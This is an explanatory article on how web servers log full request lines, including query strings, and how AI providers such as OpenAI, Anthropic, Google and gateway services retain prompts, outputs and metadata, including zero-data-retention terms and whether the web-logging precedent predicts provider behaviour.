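# Full-request logging on the web and the retention of prompts and outputs by AI providers

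## How a web server comes to store text that no program reads

A web server is a program that receives requests from browsers and other software and responds with pages, images or data. Most web servers also keep an access log, a file with one line for every request. That line normally contains the whole address requested, including parts that no program on the site ever reads. This practice, called full-request logging, is nearly as old as the web, and many people who run websites have never decided whether to use it.

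Companies that run AI models also receive text from their users, usually much more. A user sends a prompt, which is all the text and files sent to the model in one request, and the model returns an output. Providers keep some of this text for some time, for disputed reasons. Web logging looks like a precedent that might help predict what AI providers will keep, and perhaps judge what they should keep. Its value as a precedent depends on what a web server actually stores and why, both of which are easy to get slightly wrong.

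### One address and the request behind it

Suppose a public library runs a catalogue, and a visitor opens this invented address:

`library.example/search?q=insomnia&note=for+my+sister`

The part before the first slash is the name of the site. `/search` is the path, which picks out a page or a program there. Everything after the question mark is the query string. It carries two parameters, each with a name and a value, and plus signs stand in for spaces. The library's search program reads `q` and looks up books on insomnia. It ignores `note`. Perhaps an older version of the site used that parameter, or perhaps a relative typed it into the link by hand. Either way, the browser sends it:

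```
GET /search?q=insomnia&note=for+my+sister HTTP/1.1
Host: library.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0
```

The first of these lines is the request line. *HTTP/1.1*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, is the current standard for this version of the web's protocol. It defines the request line as a method, a target and a protocol version, separated by single spaces. In an ordinary request sent directly to a site, the target is the path plus any query string. The browser cannot find out which parameters the site will use, and the standard does not permit it to omit any. The standard sets no upper limit on the length of a request line and recommends that all software handle at least 8,000 bytes, enough for more than a thousand English words.

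The lines after the request line are headers, which carry information such as the make of the browser. An empty line follows, and some requests then have a body. A web form can send its contents in the query string, using the GET method, or in the body, using the POST method. Designers may prefer GET for searches because the query string lets people save and share the address of a result. W3C, the consortium that publishes many web standards, gives the example of a man who looks up a telephone in a manufacturer's catalogue. Because the site's form uses POST, he cannot bookmark the result or send it to his colleagues as a link. A server log can also store the query string.

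### The line in the log

When the library's server has answered, it adds a line like this one to its access log:

`203.0.113.7 - - [05/Dec/2026:10:14:32 +0000] "GET /search?q=insomnia&note=for+my+sister HTTP/1.1" 200 5120`

The line contains both the parameter that produced the search results and the one that had no effect. It is in the Common Log Format, which many servers can write and many analysis programs can read. The Apache HTTP Server, a widely used free web server, builds such a line from short codes that start with a percent sign, and Apache's *Log Files* explains each code.

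| Part of the line | Apache's code | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `203.0.113.7` | `%h` | Network address that the request came from, which may belong to a proxy and not to the visitor's own machine |
| `-` | `%l` | Identity reported by the visitor's machine; unreliable and nearly always missing |
| `-` | `%u` | User name, if the page was behind a password |
| `[05/Dec/2026:10:14:32 +0000]` | `%t` | Time at which the server received the request |
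| `"GET /search?… HTTP/1.1"` | `%r` | The request line |
| `200` | `%>s` | Status code; 200 means success |
| `5120` | `%b` | Size of the response in bytes, without its headers |

`note` survives because of the order in which the server works. Fielding and colleagues describe the normal procedure, in which a server reads the request line into memory, then the headers, and only then works out whether a body will follow. All of this can happen before the library's search program starts. The server writes the log entry near the end, once it has a status and a size to record, but it copies the request from the text it received at the beginning. In Apache's source code, the function behind `%r` copies a stored string that a programmer's comment describes as "the unmodified request". The function does not check what the search program read. If the program had crashed, only the status and the size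 in the log line would be different.

Apache can change the text in two ways before writing it to the file. It replaces unprintable characters with escape codes, because raw ones could corrupt the log, and it masks a password that appears in the part of a web address reserved for a user name and password. It logs a password in the query string like any other parameter. Later clean-up by the server doesn't affect `%r`. In the development version, for example, Apache can merge doubled slashes in a path before acting on it, and the format code for the path alone then records the merged version, while `%r` keeps the original slashes.

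Software that has to serve every kind of site would be hard to build any other way. *Building Protocols with HTTP*, a guide from the internet standards body IETF, lists the availability of ready-made clients, servers and proxies as one reason developers build so many applications on the web's protocol. A ready-made server doesn't come with a list of the parameters that one library's search program uses.

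### Dropping the query string

An Apache operator can nonetheless get rid of the query string with one small change. `%r` is shorthand. According to Apache's guide, the longer string `%m %U%q %H` produces exactly the same output, with `%m` for the method, `%U` for the path alone, `%q` for the query string and `%H` for the protocol version. Here is the usual instruction, followed by one that leaves out `%q`:

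```
LogFormat "%h %l %u %t \"%r\" %>s %b" common
LogFormat "%h %l %u %t \"%m %U %H\" %>s %b" pathonly
```

If the operator tells the server to use the second format, the request appears in the library's log as `"GET /search HTTP/1.1"`. This leaves out both the visitor's note to a sister and the word "insomnia", because the codes can only include or omit the whole query string. A librarian who wants to know only what people search for can have the search program write its own record of `q`, or can run a script that trims the log afterwards.

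The Combined Log Format adds two headers to each log line. One of them, the Referer (a misspelling that the standard has kept), gives the address of the page the visitor came from. When a visitor clicks from the search results to a book on the same site, the browser normally sends the full address of the results page with the request. The query string that the operator removed then appears again in the log line for that request, so an operator who wants it out of the log has to deal with the Referer field as well.

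### What the standard formats leave out

If the library's form had used POST, the same search with the same two parameters would have left this:

`203.0.113.7 - - [05/Dec/2026:10:14:32 +0000] "POST /search HTTP/1.1" 200 5120`

Neither the Common Log Format nor the Combined one includes the body of the request or the response. The library's log records that the server successfully sent 5,120 bytes, but not which books were on the list. Both formats also omit most headers, although an operator can add any header by name. Apache's reference page lists about forty log codes, including codes for cookies, the time taken to serve a request and the state of the connection when the response ended, but none for the body of a request or response. The version of the common format that Microsoft describes for Windows servers also ends with the status and the number of bytes. Microsoft's sample line, from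 2004, includes a query string.

Bodies can still reach the disk by other routes. Apache has a script log, which records the input and output of the programs that the server runs to build pages, though its guide restricts this log to testing and warns against using it on live servers. Anything such a program prints to its error stream goes into the server's error log, so a developer who prints a submitted form while debugging will find it there. Any application can also save what it receives in a database. In each of these cases, someone has written or switched on something for the purpose, or forgotten to switch it off, whereas the query string is logged without anyone having to set this up.

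### Other copies of the same address

The access log is one of several places where the address may end up. The security organisation OWASP, in *Information exposure through query strings in url*, lists the Referer header, web logs, shared systems, browser history and the browser's cache. Security guidance from UT Austin adds bookmarks. OWASP also points out that encrypting the connection does not prevent this exposure. Encryption protects the address from an eavesdropper on the line, but the browser has the plain text before encrypting it and the server has it after decrypting.

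A proxy passes requests along on someone else's behalf. For an unencrypted site, the standard requires the browser to send the proxy the complete address, which the proxy can log. For an encrypted site, the browser ordinarily asks the proxy to open a tunnel, and that request names only the host and port. A delivery network is a company that answers requests for a site from machines close to the visitor. It usually has to decrypt the requests to do this, so it can log the query string as easily as the site can. Analytics scripts make another copy when they report the address of each page view to the firm that counts the visitors. An operator who deletes `%q` from one configuration file therefore keeps query strings out of only one log. Putting secrets in addresses is dangerous largely because the addresses can be recorded in so many places.

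### The quarrel of April 1995

The wording that put the raw request line into web logs is older than Apache. In February 1994 Rob McCool, who wrote an early and popular web server at the American supercomputing centre NCSA, proposed a log format on www-talk, the web developers' mailing list. McCool (1994) wrote in *Re: proposals for log file format changes* that the request field would hold the first line of the request "as sent by the client". A few days later Roy Fielding (1994), a graduate student at Irvine and later an editor of the protocol standard, replied that he now preferred a log whose fields the operator could choose, because people wanted to add the Referer and he was worried about their disk space.

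The next year, Paul Phillips (1995) told the list that he had "a serious problem" with the rule of recording the request line exactly as it came. He was writing a new web server, with reliable logging as one of its selling points. On a typical server, requests for `/dirname`, `/dirname/` and `/dirname/index.html` all fetch the same page. A log of raw requests records that page under three different paths, and a program that counts visits needs the server's settings to add them up. Phillips intended to log the file that the server found, unless somebody gave him a really good reason not to.

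Brian Behlendorf (1995), one of the founders of the Apache project, partly agreed. A script could merge the three forms later, but only if it had the site's settings from that day, which may be gone if the site changes often. The requested object could also differ from the delivered one in other ways, for example when a server chose among several versions of a page. Still, he thought there were good reasons to know the original request when debugging. Phillips answered in *Re: Common Log format* (1995) that he was prepared to log both, but if only one could be logged, he thought most people would rather know what the server had sent.

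Fielding (1995) was blunter, writing that recording the line exactly as it came "is what a log is for" and that writing down a different request would be lying. He said that merging the three forms was trivial and that his own log analyser had done it since its first version. He also used the difference that Phillips wanted to erase, because a large number of requests for `/dirname` without its slash usually meant that somebody had published the wrong link. If a server altered requests before logging them, he could not rely on it "for maintenance and security checks".

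Fielding seems to be right, at least on the narrow point, because software can turn a raw record into a tidy one but can't reliably reconstruct the raw record from the tidy one. His reason also applies to the parameter that no program reads, although he was not discussing it. If a thousand visitors suddenly arrive with `note` in the address, a newsletter may contain a broken link, or someone may be probing the site for weaknesses. A log limited to what the search program understood would not show either problem.

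But Fielding's argument is about falsifying a record, and it gives less support to recording everything. The year before, he had proposed letting operators leave out whole fields. A log without `%q` falls between falsifying a record and leaving out a field. It shows a request for `/search` that never arrived in quite that form, though anyone who has seen the configuration can allow for that. Nobody in these messages mentioned privacy or search terms. Phillips and Fielding both wanted a more reliable log but disagreed about what it should record reliably.

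Letting each operator choose what to log solved the problem. Behlendorf had suggested describing the log line with a string of variables, and Chris Adie (1995), of Edinburgh University, turned this into a "log template" of percent codes, with one code for the literal request and another for the document served. Apache's codes work on the same principle. Its configurable log began as an experimental module that operators had to add themselves, and in version 1.2 it replaced the older module, which could write only the common format.

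### A default, and who changes it

If an operator turns on logging in Apache without specifying a format, the server uses the Common Log Format, which includes `%r`. The logging module writes no access log unless a configuration file enables one, but the files that people install generally do. The default settings in openSUSE, a Linux distribution, use `%r` in both the common and the combined format, and according to Packt's *Understanding the Apache access logs*, the combined format is the default in most installations. Microsoft describes its version of the common format as fixed, so an operator who wants different contents has to choose another format or do without. On other servers, operators can skip chosen requests, trim fields, or keep no access log.

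Operators have little financial reason to log less. Apache's guide says an access log grows by a megabyte or more per 10,000 requests, or just over a hundred bytes each. In line with Fielding's view, the guide also advises that logs are "more useful when they contain a complete record of server activity" and that it is often easier to filter them later. The log format sets no date for deletion, so a file grows until the operator arranges for the system to start new ones and discard the old. Many Linux distributions include a tool that does this on a schedule.

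Privacy objections began soon after the 1995 quarrel, and the obstacle has mostly been the same default. By June of that year, in a discussion of the HTML standard, David Morris had listed the server log among the places where form data could be exposed. Connolly (1995) replied in *Re: HTML 2.0 LAST CALL* that this was a matter for the HTTP specification instead. In August 2002 Everyman, a programmer advising the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, proposed that Apache add a switch to cut each logged request at the question mark. Everyman (2002) argued in *httpd logs and QUERY_STRING* that the query string was superfluous in a server log, since whoever wrote the search program could record the search terms separately. Another member of the forum replied that Apache's existing settings could already do it. Everyman then advised the group instead to ask Apache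 to leave the parameters out by default and let the operators who needed them edit the configuration file.

The following April, about eighteen technologists and policy specialists met in New York to discuss server logs and planned a free tool for trimming them. "Most people don't give it any thought," the consultant Richard Smith told The Register in *The trails left in Web server logs* (2003); they logged anything by default and worried at most about disk space. John Young, who attended the meeting and ran the document site Cryptome, deleted his logs every day. Apache's default format still includes the whole request line.

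## What AI providers keep of a prompt and its answer

A prompt normally travels to an AI service in the body of a POST request, and Apache's standard log formats don't record the body. If a provider kept only a log in one of those formats, it would have the time, network address and path (such as `/v1/messages`) of each request, but not the prompt. Providers do keep the text of prompts, often in several places built for different purposes, so a user who deletes one copy may not delete the others.

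### The copies one question can leave

Suppose the library visitor gives up on the catalogue and opens a chatbot. She attaches a letter from her sister's doctor, writes that her sister has barely slept since a divorce, and asks what might help. She gives the answer a thumbs-up, and a week later she deletes the conversation.

Her request produces metadata, meaning data about the request other than its content. The *US privacy policy* of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was updated in September 2026 and lists the network address, browser settings, time, device, approximate location and features used among the data the company collects. Most of this is also typical of a web server's log. OpenAI shares personal data with the firms that supply its hosting, customer support and web analytics, among others. Deleting a chat does not necessarily remove the metadata. According to Google's *Gemini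 Apps Privacy Notice*, for example, Google keeps information about how often someone uses its Gemini chatbot until that person deletes the whole Google account.

The conversation also goes into her history, the list of past chats in the app. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat normally stays there until the user deletes it, whether or not she archives it. When she deletes it, OpenAI removes it from her view at once and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The doctor's letter may remain after the chat is deleted, because ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately in a part of the account called Library, and she would have to delete that copy as well.

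On a work account, her employer's administrators might also have been able to read the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers organisations a compliance service that stores transcripts of some sessions run on employees' own machines. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it keeps them for six years unless the organisation has set its own finite period.

Some chatbots also write memory summaries, which are short notes about a user for later conversations. A note might record that the user has a sister with insomnia. OpenAI lists deleting memories separately from deleting conversations, so a user who wants to remove such a detail should probably check both. A temporary chat creates no memories and stays out of the history, though OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

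That safety copy resembles an abuse-monitoring log, a store of prompts and outputs that a provider can search for misuse. OpenAI describes such logs in most detail for its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to its models. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of nearly every kind of API request for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of misuse. Since each prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation, a log of ten exchanges could contain the doctor's letter ten times.

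According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, OpenAI allows authorised employees with a specific need and specialised contractors to read stored API text. Anthropic describes tighter controls on the text it keeps from its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read that text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see it in cases such as an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

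The text of a conversation may be kept much longer if a classifier flags it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives limits of two years for the text and seven for the classifier's scores. Anthropic may therefore hold the scores for up to five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can check them against it.

The thumbs-up may have done more to preserve her text than anything else she did. Anthropic keeps the data associated with feedback for five years. Google's Keep Activity setting saves a user's chats. Even when it is off, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, including their files, along with any feedback, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. Human reviewers also read a subset of ordinary chats. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and says this is why deleting one's activity doesn't delete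 them. This helps hide her identity from the reviewer, but it also means she can't delete the reviewed chat, and it does not by itself remove her sister's name from the letter.

If she allows training, her text may also go into a training set, where Anthropic may keep it in de-identified form for up to five years. Deleting the chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from training runs already under way or models already trained. OpenAI's promise to delete chats likewise doesn't cover those it has already de-identified and separated from the account.

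Providers keep backups and caches for shorter periods. Google keeps even unsaved chats for 72 hours and gives a possible system failure as one reason. OpenAI may keep a Library file from a company's workspace in backups for up to 30 days after the file becomes inactive. A prompt cache stores intermediate numbers the model computed from a prompt, so that it doesn't have to recompute them when the same text comes in again. OpenAI keeps these numbers for at most 24 hours.

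Another copy may exist outside the provider. Anthropic warns that when its model fetches a web page, the site's publisher may retain the address. If the chatbot had searched the library's catalogue for sleep books, the word "insomnia" could again be in the library's access log.

### Terms in force in late 2026

How long a provider keeps the text, and whether it uses the text to train a model, depends a good deal on whether the user is a consumer or a business. Businesses have separate terms, such as those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. OpenAI tells business customers that the owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can set a retention period of 90 days or more. The table gives a date where the company provides one.

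| Product | Default window | After a user's deletion | Training | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, US consumer plans (OpenAI, 10 September 2026) | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 30 days for temporary chats | OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat or has security or legal reasons to keep it | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may keep banned content; no fixed limit |
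| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI, undated) | Until deletion, or the period the workspace's owner sets | Same 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | No by default | Longer for security reasons; no fixed limit |
| OpenAI's API (OpenAI, undated) | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store text until deletion | Varies by feature | No, unless the customer opts in | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
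| Claude, consumer plans (Anthropic, undated) | In the account, where the user can delete it at any time; up to 5 years de-identified if the user allows training | Anthropic removes it within 30 days | Yes, while the user's model-improvement setting is on | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Claude's API (Anthropic, undated) | Up to 30 days; longer for features such as file storage | For stored files, the customer controls deletion | No, without express permission | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
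| Gemini, consumer accounts (Google, 27 March and 5 May 2026) | 18 months; the user can choose 3 or 36 months or no limit; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Chats that reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Longer for security and abuse prevention; no fixed limit |

The most common retention period is 30 days, but it doesn't always start at the same point. For API text, it starts when the prompt arrives or the model produces its answer. For saved chats, it starts when the user deletes the chat, so ChatGPT chats that are never deleted have no time limit. Gemini's ordinary consumer chats expire after 18 months by default. Google's work and school accounts may have different terms.

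Anthropic says in its developer documentation that it does not retain API conversation content by default, except for text sent to or produced by its most capable models. But on its help page for organisations, it promises to delete content within 30 days. The help page seems safer to rely on, because the developer documentation also mentions a setting named "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", and customers would have little reason to negotiate a zero-retention arrangement if zero retention were already the default.

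Legal requirements can also override any of these retention periods. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

### Six companies' policies in 2025, and what has changed

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared a wider group of companies. They collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and following its links to narrower policies and help pages. Because some of these were too general, the researchers also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents a new user would see. They coded the text by hand, mostly using categories from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding. They did not use language models for the analysis because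 they worried about errors.

The main finding is that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in the chatbot's interface, and their summary table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Business customers are mostly opted out by default, while consumers have to opt out themselves, where they can. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system.

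The findings on retention are less clear. The table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but in the text all six companies appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Both could be right if the table describes ordinary chats and the text describes exceptions, but the researchers don't say so. "Indefinitely" also seems to cover both keeping a chat until its user deletes it, as OpenAI does with ordinary chats, and keeping one against the user's wishes.

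Only Microsoft described removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. The others may do so without mentioning it, but King and colleagues reasonably ask where a company should disclose this if not in its privacy policy. They also cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters could identify at least one person from the chats the workers shared. This reporting is better evidence about practice than any policy, because a policy describes what a company allows itself to do but not how often it does it.

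Anthropic changed its terms while the study was under way. It had previously trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records the new rule, which took effect on 25 September 2025 and allows training unless the user turns the setting off. If a user opts out, Anthropic may still process chats that its safety systems have flagged or that the user has reported through feedback. In the same update, Anthropic introduced the five-year retention period for people who allow training and kept the 30-day period for everyone else. King and colleagues learned of the change before publication and counted Anthropic among the companies that train by default.

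Other terms have since changed. The researchers wrote in 2025 that Google gave no clear route for opting out of training, although their own table listed one. In its current notice, Google states clearly that when Keep Activity is off, it doesn't train on future chats unless the user sends feedback. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, the company now also uses past chats to choose advertisements for people on its Free and Go plans, where personalised ads are available and the user has consented. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and that it will tell users if this changes.

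OpenAI also revised its business terms in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*. Under the revision, workspace administrators can view, export and delete any member's conversations, and OpenAI can keep deleted conversations past 30 days when it considers this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The earlier wording allowed longer retention only for legal requirements.

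### Zero data retention and its limits

A business that doesn't want its provider to keep any text can ask for zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, Anthropic does not keep prompts or responses "at rest" (in storage) after returning the answer. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request. Neither company offers ZDR on its consumer plans. Businesses need approval to use OpenAI's version and must arrange Anthropic's through its sales team. Anthropic does not automatically extend ZDR to a customer's other organisations.

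For a ZDR customer, OpenAI leaves the customer's text out of the abuse-monitoring log and turns off the option to store responses for later use, even if a developer's code enables it. Under a milder arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves the text out of the log but still allows storage, so the customer can keep using features that depend on stored text. Under either arrangement, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

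Many features can't work without storage, and ZDR does not cover them. At Anthropic these include batch processing, where a customer submits many prompts to run later (29 days' retention), and code execution, where the model runs programs in a container on Anthropic's machines (up to 30 days). Anthropic also keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and transcripts of agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's exclusions are much the same and also include fine-tuning, in which a customer trains its own version of a model. ZDR also doesn't cover Anthropic's ordinary chat apps for teams and enterprises, or anything a developer tries out in the company's web console.

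A customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can easily use a feature the agreement doesn't cover without noticing, because Anthropic's system lets such requests through. A programmer who moves a job from ordinary requests to batch processing, for example, creates a 29-day record of prompts that previously left none, and gets no error message. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for customers with health data, which falls under the American health-privacy law HIPAA, the system mostly rejects requests that use a feature outside the agreement.

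Anthropic and OpenAI both allow something derived from a prompt to be kept briefly under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's prompt cache is eligible for ZDR because it holds only numbers computed from the text and hashes, which are short fingerprints of it. OpenAI also allows caching under ZDR, and may store the computed numbers in encrypted form on the local machine for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's message threads are not eligible, even though they hold a conversation encrypted in memory for no more than an hour after its last use and never write it to durable storage.

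Providers keep some data even under ZDR. Anthropic may keep prompts and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, and for as long as the law requires. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review them and report them as required by law. ZDR mostly doesn't cover metadata either. For example, Anthropic may keep usage statistics if a customer has turned on metrics in Claude Code, its programming tool. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, so customers normally can't use them under ZDR.

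For Anthropic to keep a flagged conversation under ZDR, some program has to examine the text while the request is in progress and save it if it is flagged. "Zero" retention therefore applies only to text that passes an automatic check. For most customers that will be nearly all of their text, but someone whose ordinary work looks suspicious to a classifier, such as a security researcher, has less reason to expect that theirs won't be kept.

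### Logs kept by intermediaries

A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement binds only the model provider, but other companies may handle the prompt before it reaches the provider. For example, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon processes the data under its own terms. Another common intermediary is an AI gateway, which sits between an application and one or more model providers, much as a proxy sits between a browser and a website. Developers use gateways to track costs and troubleshoot failures.

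According to *Logging*, updated in November 2026 by the network company Cloudflare, each log entry in the company's gateways can include the full prompt and response, as well as the time, cost, duration and number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text). Cloudflare turns these logs on by default for each gateway. If the library had a ZDR contract for its chatbot but routed the requests through such a gateway, the model provider might keep nothing of the doctor's question while Cloudflare stored both the question and the answer for the library's developers to read.

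This default goes further than Apache's, because the gateway logs bodies unless the developer prevents it. An application can add the header `cf-aig-collect-log-payload: false` to any request, and Cloudflare then records the metadata without the text. This gives finer control than an Apache format string, because a developer can use it for a single sensitive request. The header affects only the gateway's own logs, not what Cloudflare exports to other systems through its Logpush service.

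## Whether the comparison holds

Cloudflare's gateway stores prompts by default, much as Apache stores query strings, though both can be configured not to. Parallels like this could be used to reason from the older practice to the newer one. The argument below is one possible version, reconstructed here rather than taken from a particular author.

1. Web servers normally record the whole request line, including text that no program on the site uses.
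2. A prompt is also text that a user sends to a server in a web request, and much of it also goes unused.
3. Organisations that receive similar text in similar ways keep similar records of it.
4. *First conclusion:* AI providers will probably keep everything they receive.
5. Full-request logging is common, and most people have put up with it for thirty years.
6. If a practice is acceptable for one kind of text, it is acceptable for similar text.
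7. *Second conclusion:* AI providers may keep everything they receive. If a complete record is more useful than a partial one, perhaps they should.

Step 4 is a forecast that providers' behaviour can confirm or refute, while step 7 is a judgement about what providers are entitled to do. The two need separate support, because someone could be certain that providers will keep everything and still think it wrong.

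### Three ways for text to go unused

The word "unused" in step 2 covers at least three situations. Text is *unread* if the program that answers the request never processes it. It is *inert* if the program processes it but would have given the same answer without it. It is *dormant* if it was used once and nobody has consulted it since.

The library visitor's `note` parameter is never read, whereas the word "insomnia" in the same address is used for the search and goes unused once the results load. Most prompts are like the search word. The model processes the text to produce an answer, and then nobody looks at it again. In a long conversation, the text stays in use for longer because each new prompt includes the earlier turns.

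Some cases are harder to place, such as requests that a service refuses before they reach the model. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for using many companies' models, a customer who has forbidden retention gets an error when calling a model that requires it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The model never processes that prompt, so it is about as unread as `note`. But Bedrock can also refuse a request because it has detected an image that appears to show child sexual abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon may then store and review the image. The model may not have processed this request either, but another program has examined it closely, and it is more likely than most to be kept.

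A length limit can also make the log differ from what the model reads. If an application cuts off the end of a long document to make it fit, the model doesn't read the missing part, but a copy made before the cut will still include it. The log can also leave out text that the model did read. vLLM, a widely used free program for running models on a server, has a setting that limits how many characters of a prompt it prints in its log. There is no limit by default, but if an operator sets it to 500, the log will omit everything after the first 500 characters of a prompt.

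Suppose the doctor's letter contains a paragraph about parking at the clinic. The model processes the paragraph, which probably has no effect on the answer. To show this, someone would have to send the letter many times with and without the paragraph and compare the answers, because a model normally picks its words partly at random and can answer identical prompts differently. No provider is likely to do this for every paragraph it receives. Text that doesn't affect the answer can also still be revealing, since directions to a car park may show which clinic the sister attends.

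Finally, the visitor may close her laptop before the answer appears and never go back to it. The three terms don't fit this case well, because they describe text that somebody sent. The provider produced the answer, and a classifier may have scanned it, but the visitor has not used it. The closest thing on the web is a page that a browser loads but nobody reads, for which the access log records the size but not the text.

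These distinctions weaken the inference that if web servers keep even useless text, AI providers will surely keep useful text. A web server keeps the useless `note` parameter only because it copies the whole request line. Whether prompts get the same treatment depends on where they are in the request and what the software does with that part.

### Where the prompt travels

Prompts normally travel in request bodies, as in Cloudflare's sample call for developers, and the standard web logs leave bodies out. The precedent therefore counts against step 4 on this point.

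The absence of request bodies from the standard log formats is weak evidence of what anyone wants to keep. These formats copy the first line of the request, which includes any query string but not the body. A visitor's search for insomnia on a library's website therefore appears in the log if the form uses GET but not if it uses POST, a difference she has no reason to notice.

The software that people use to run AI models is more direct evidence, and its defaults vary. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* describes the settings of vLLM in successive versions. An earlier version logged requests unless the operator disabled logging, while a later one logs them only if the operator enables it. An operator who never changed the settings would therefore have stopped logging requests just by upgrading. Later versions made prompts even harder to log. In *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, a thread on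 the project's forum, a user had turned on logging for both requests and outputs but found only the outputs. The reply said that prompt text now appears only at the debug logging level, which the user had apparently also set.

Bedrock can deliver full prompts and outputs to a customer's own storage, but AWS says this feature is off by default. Amazon's ordinary activity log is more like an access log. It records who called a model but not the messages, according to Barking Iguana's study notes, *Flash Cards · Governance*. OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many providers, keeps prompts only if the customer opts in, with exceptions for child-abuse material and for certain models whose safety rules require retention. The software company Agno went further in October 2025 and turned off even access logs by default in its system for running AI agents. Its *Reduce noise and risk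 with AgentOS access logs off by default* (2025) gives the risk of accidentally logging sensitive data as one reason.

Cloudflare's gateway is the main exception among these products. It has let customers leave the text out of its logs only since March 2026, when Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) recommended the option to those who wanted usage figures but no stored prompts. The sample is small and somewhat haphazard, and the largest providers run their own software, whose settings they don't publish. But if AI developers had simply inherited the habit of full-request logging from the web, more of these products would probably work like Cloudflare's.

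### Retention by decision

Step 3 has more problems with the large providers, because the same company often treats very similar requests differently. On Bedrock, Amazon does not retain prompts sent to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings. It keeps prompts sent to the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 for up to 30 days, and customers must agree to possible human review before using that model. For most of OpenAI's models, AWS says it keeps only traffic that a classifier flags. A customer could send the doctor's letter to all three through Bedrock and leave three different records.

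The stated purposes of retention can explain why Anthropic requires it for only some models, but a logging convention can't. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires retention for models that could do more damage if misused, on the grounds that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's other models keep the customer's existing settings.

OpenAI faced a similar problem but responded differently. In August 2026 it announced that it was testing a way to detect such misuse without retaining business customers' text, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By October the two companies were competing over zero data retention, according to Forlini (2026) in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*. In November Anthropic relaxed its policy to let enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their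 own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. OpenAI similarly requires customers who use its system to set up storage that they control. In both cases some of the text may well still exist, but the provider has less access to it.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own statements, and their practice may be worse. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Dragos sent out nearly two million bait prompts and concluded that zero-retention promises had not always held. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells protection against leaked secrets, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, a provider that keeps text after promising not to would need a different explanation from a web server that follows its default log format.

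### Answers, accounts and histories

Access logs don't contain responses, so a provider that logged every request body would still have only the user's half of the conversation. On the web this often matters little, because anyone with the library's log can repeat the search for insomnia and, unless the catalogue has changed, get much the same list of books. But a chatbot may give a different answer each time, and once the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody outside the company can rerun the prompt on it.

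The value of a stored answer depends on what it will be used for. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) examined how current models respond to questions about security and privacy. It took its prompts from WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million real conversations, but discarded the answers because outdated models had written them and because the study needed several responses to each prompt to see whether a model was consistent. The old answers were useless for that study, but someone who wants to know what a chatbot told the visitor about her sister's medication needs the original answer, and a fresh one would be misleading. This is a better reason for keeping outputs than anyone normally has for keeping copies of web pages, but it doesn't come from the comparison with web logging.

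Stored prompts also reveal more about who wrote them. The library's log seldom identifies a visitor, whereas someone who uses a chatbot through an account leaves a series of prompts under one identity. Participants in *Promptile* (2026), a study of how people reuse their old prompts, exported their chat histories. The researchers kept roughly the latest month from each person, which averaged 192 prompts and ranged from 41 to 594. The exports can contain much more than prompts. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) drew on histories from four AI platforms and recovered the replies, the searches the system had run, the URLs it had found and the sources it had cited, where the platform exposed them. Before sending any of the prompts to a model again, the researchers used another model to check them for names, addresses, account numbers and passwords.

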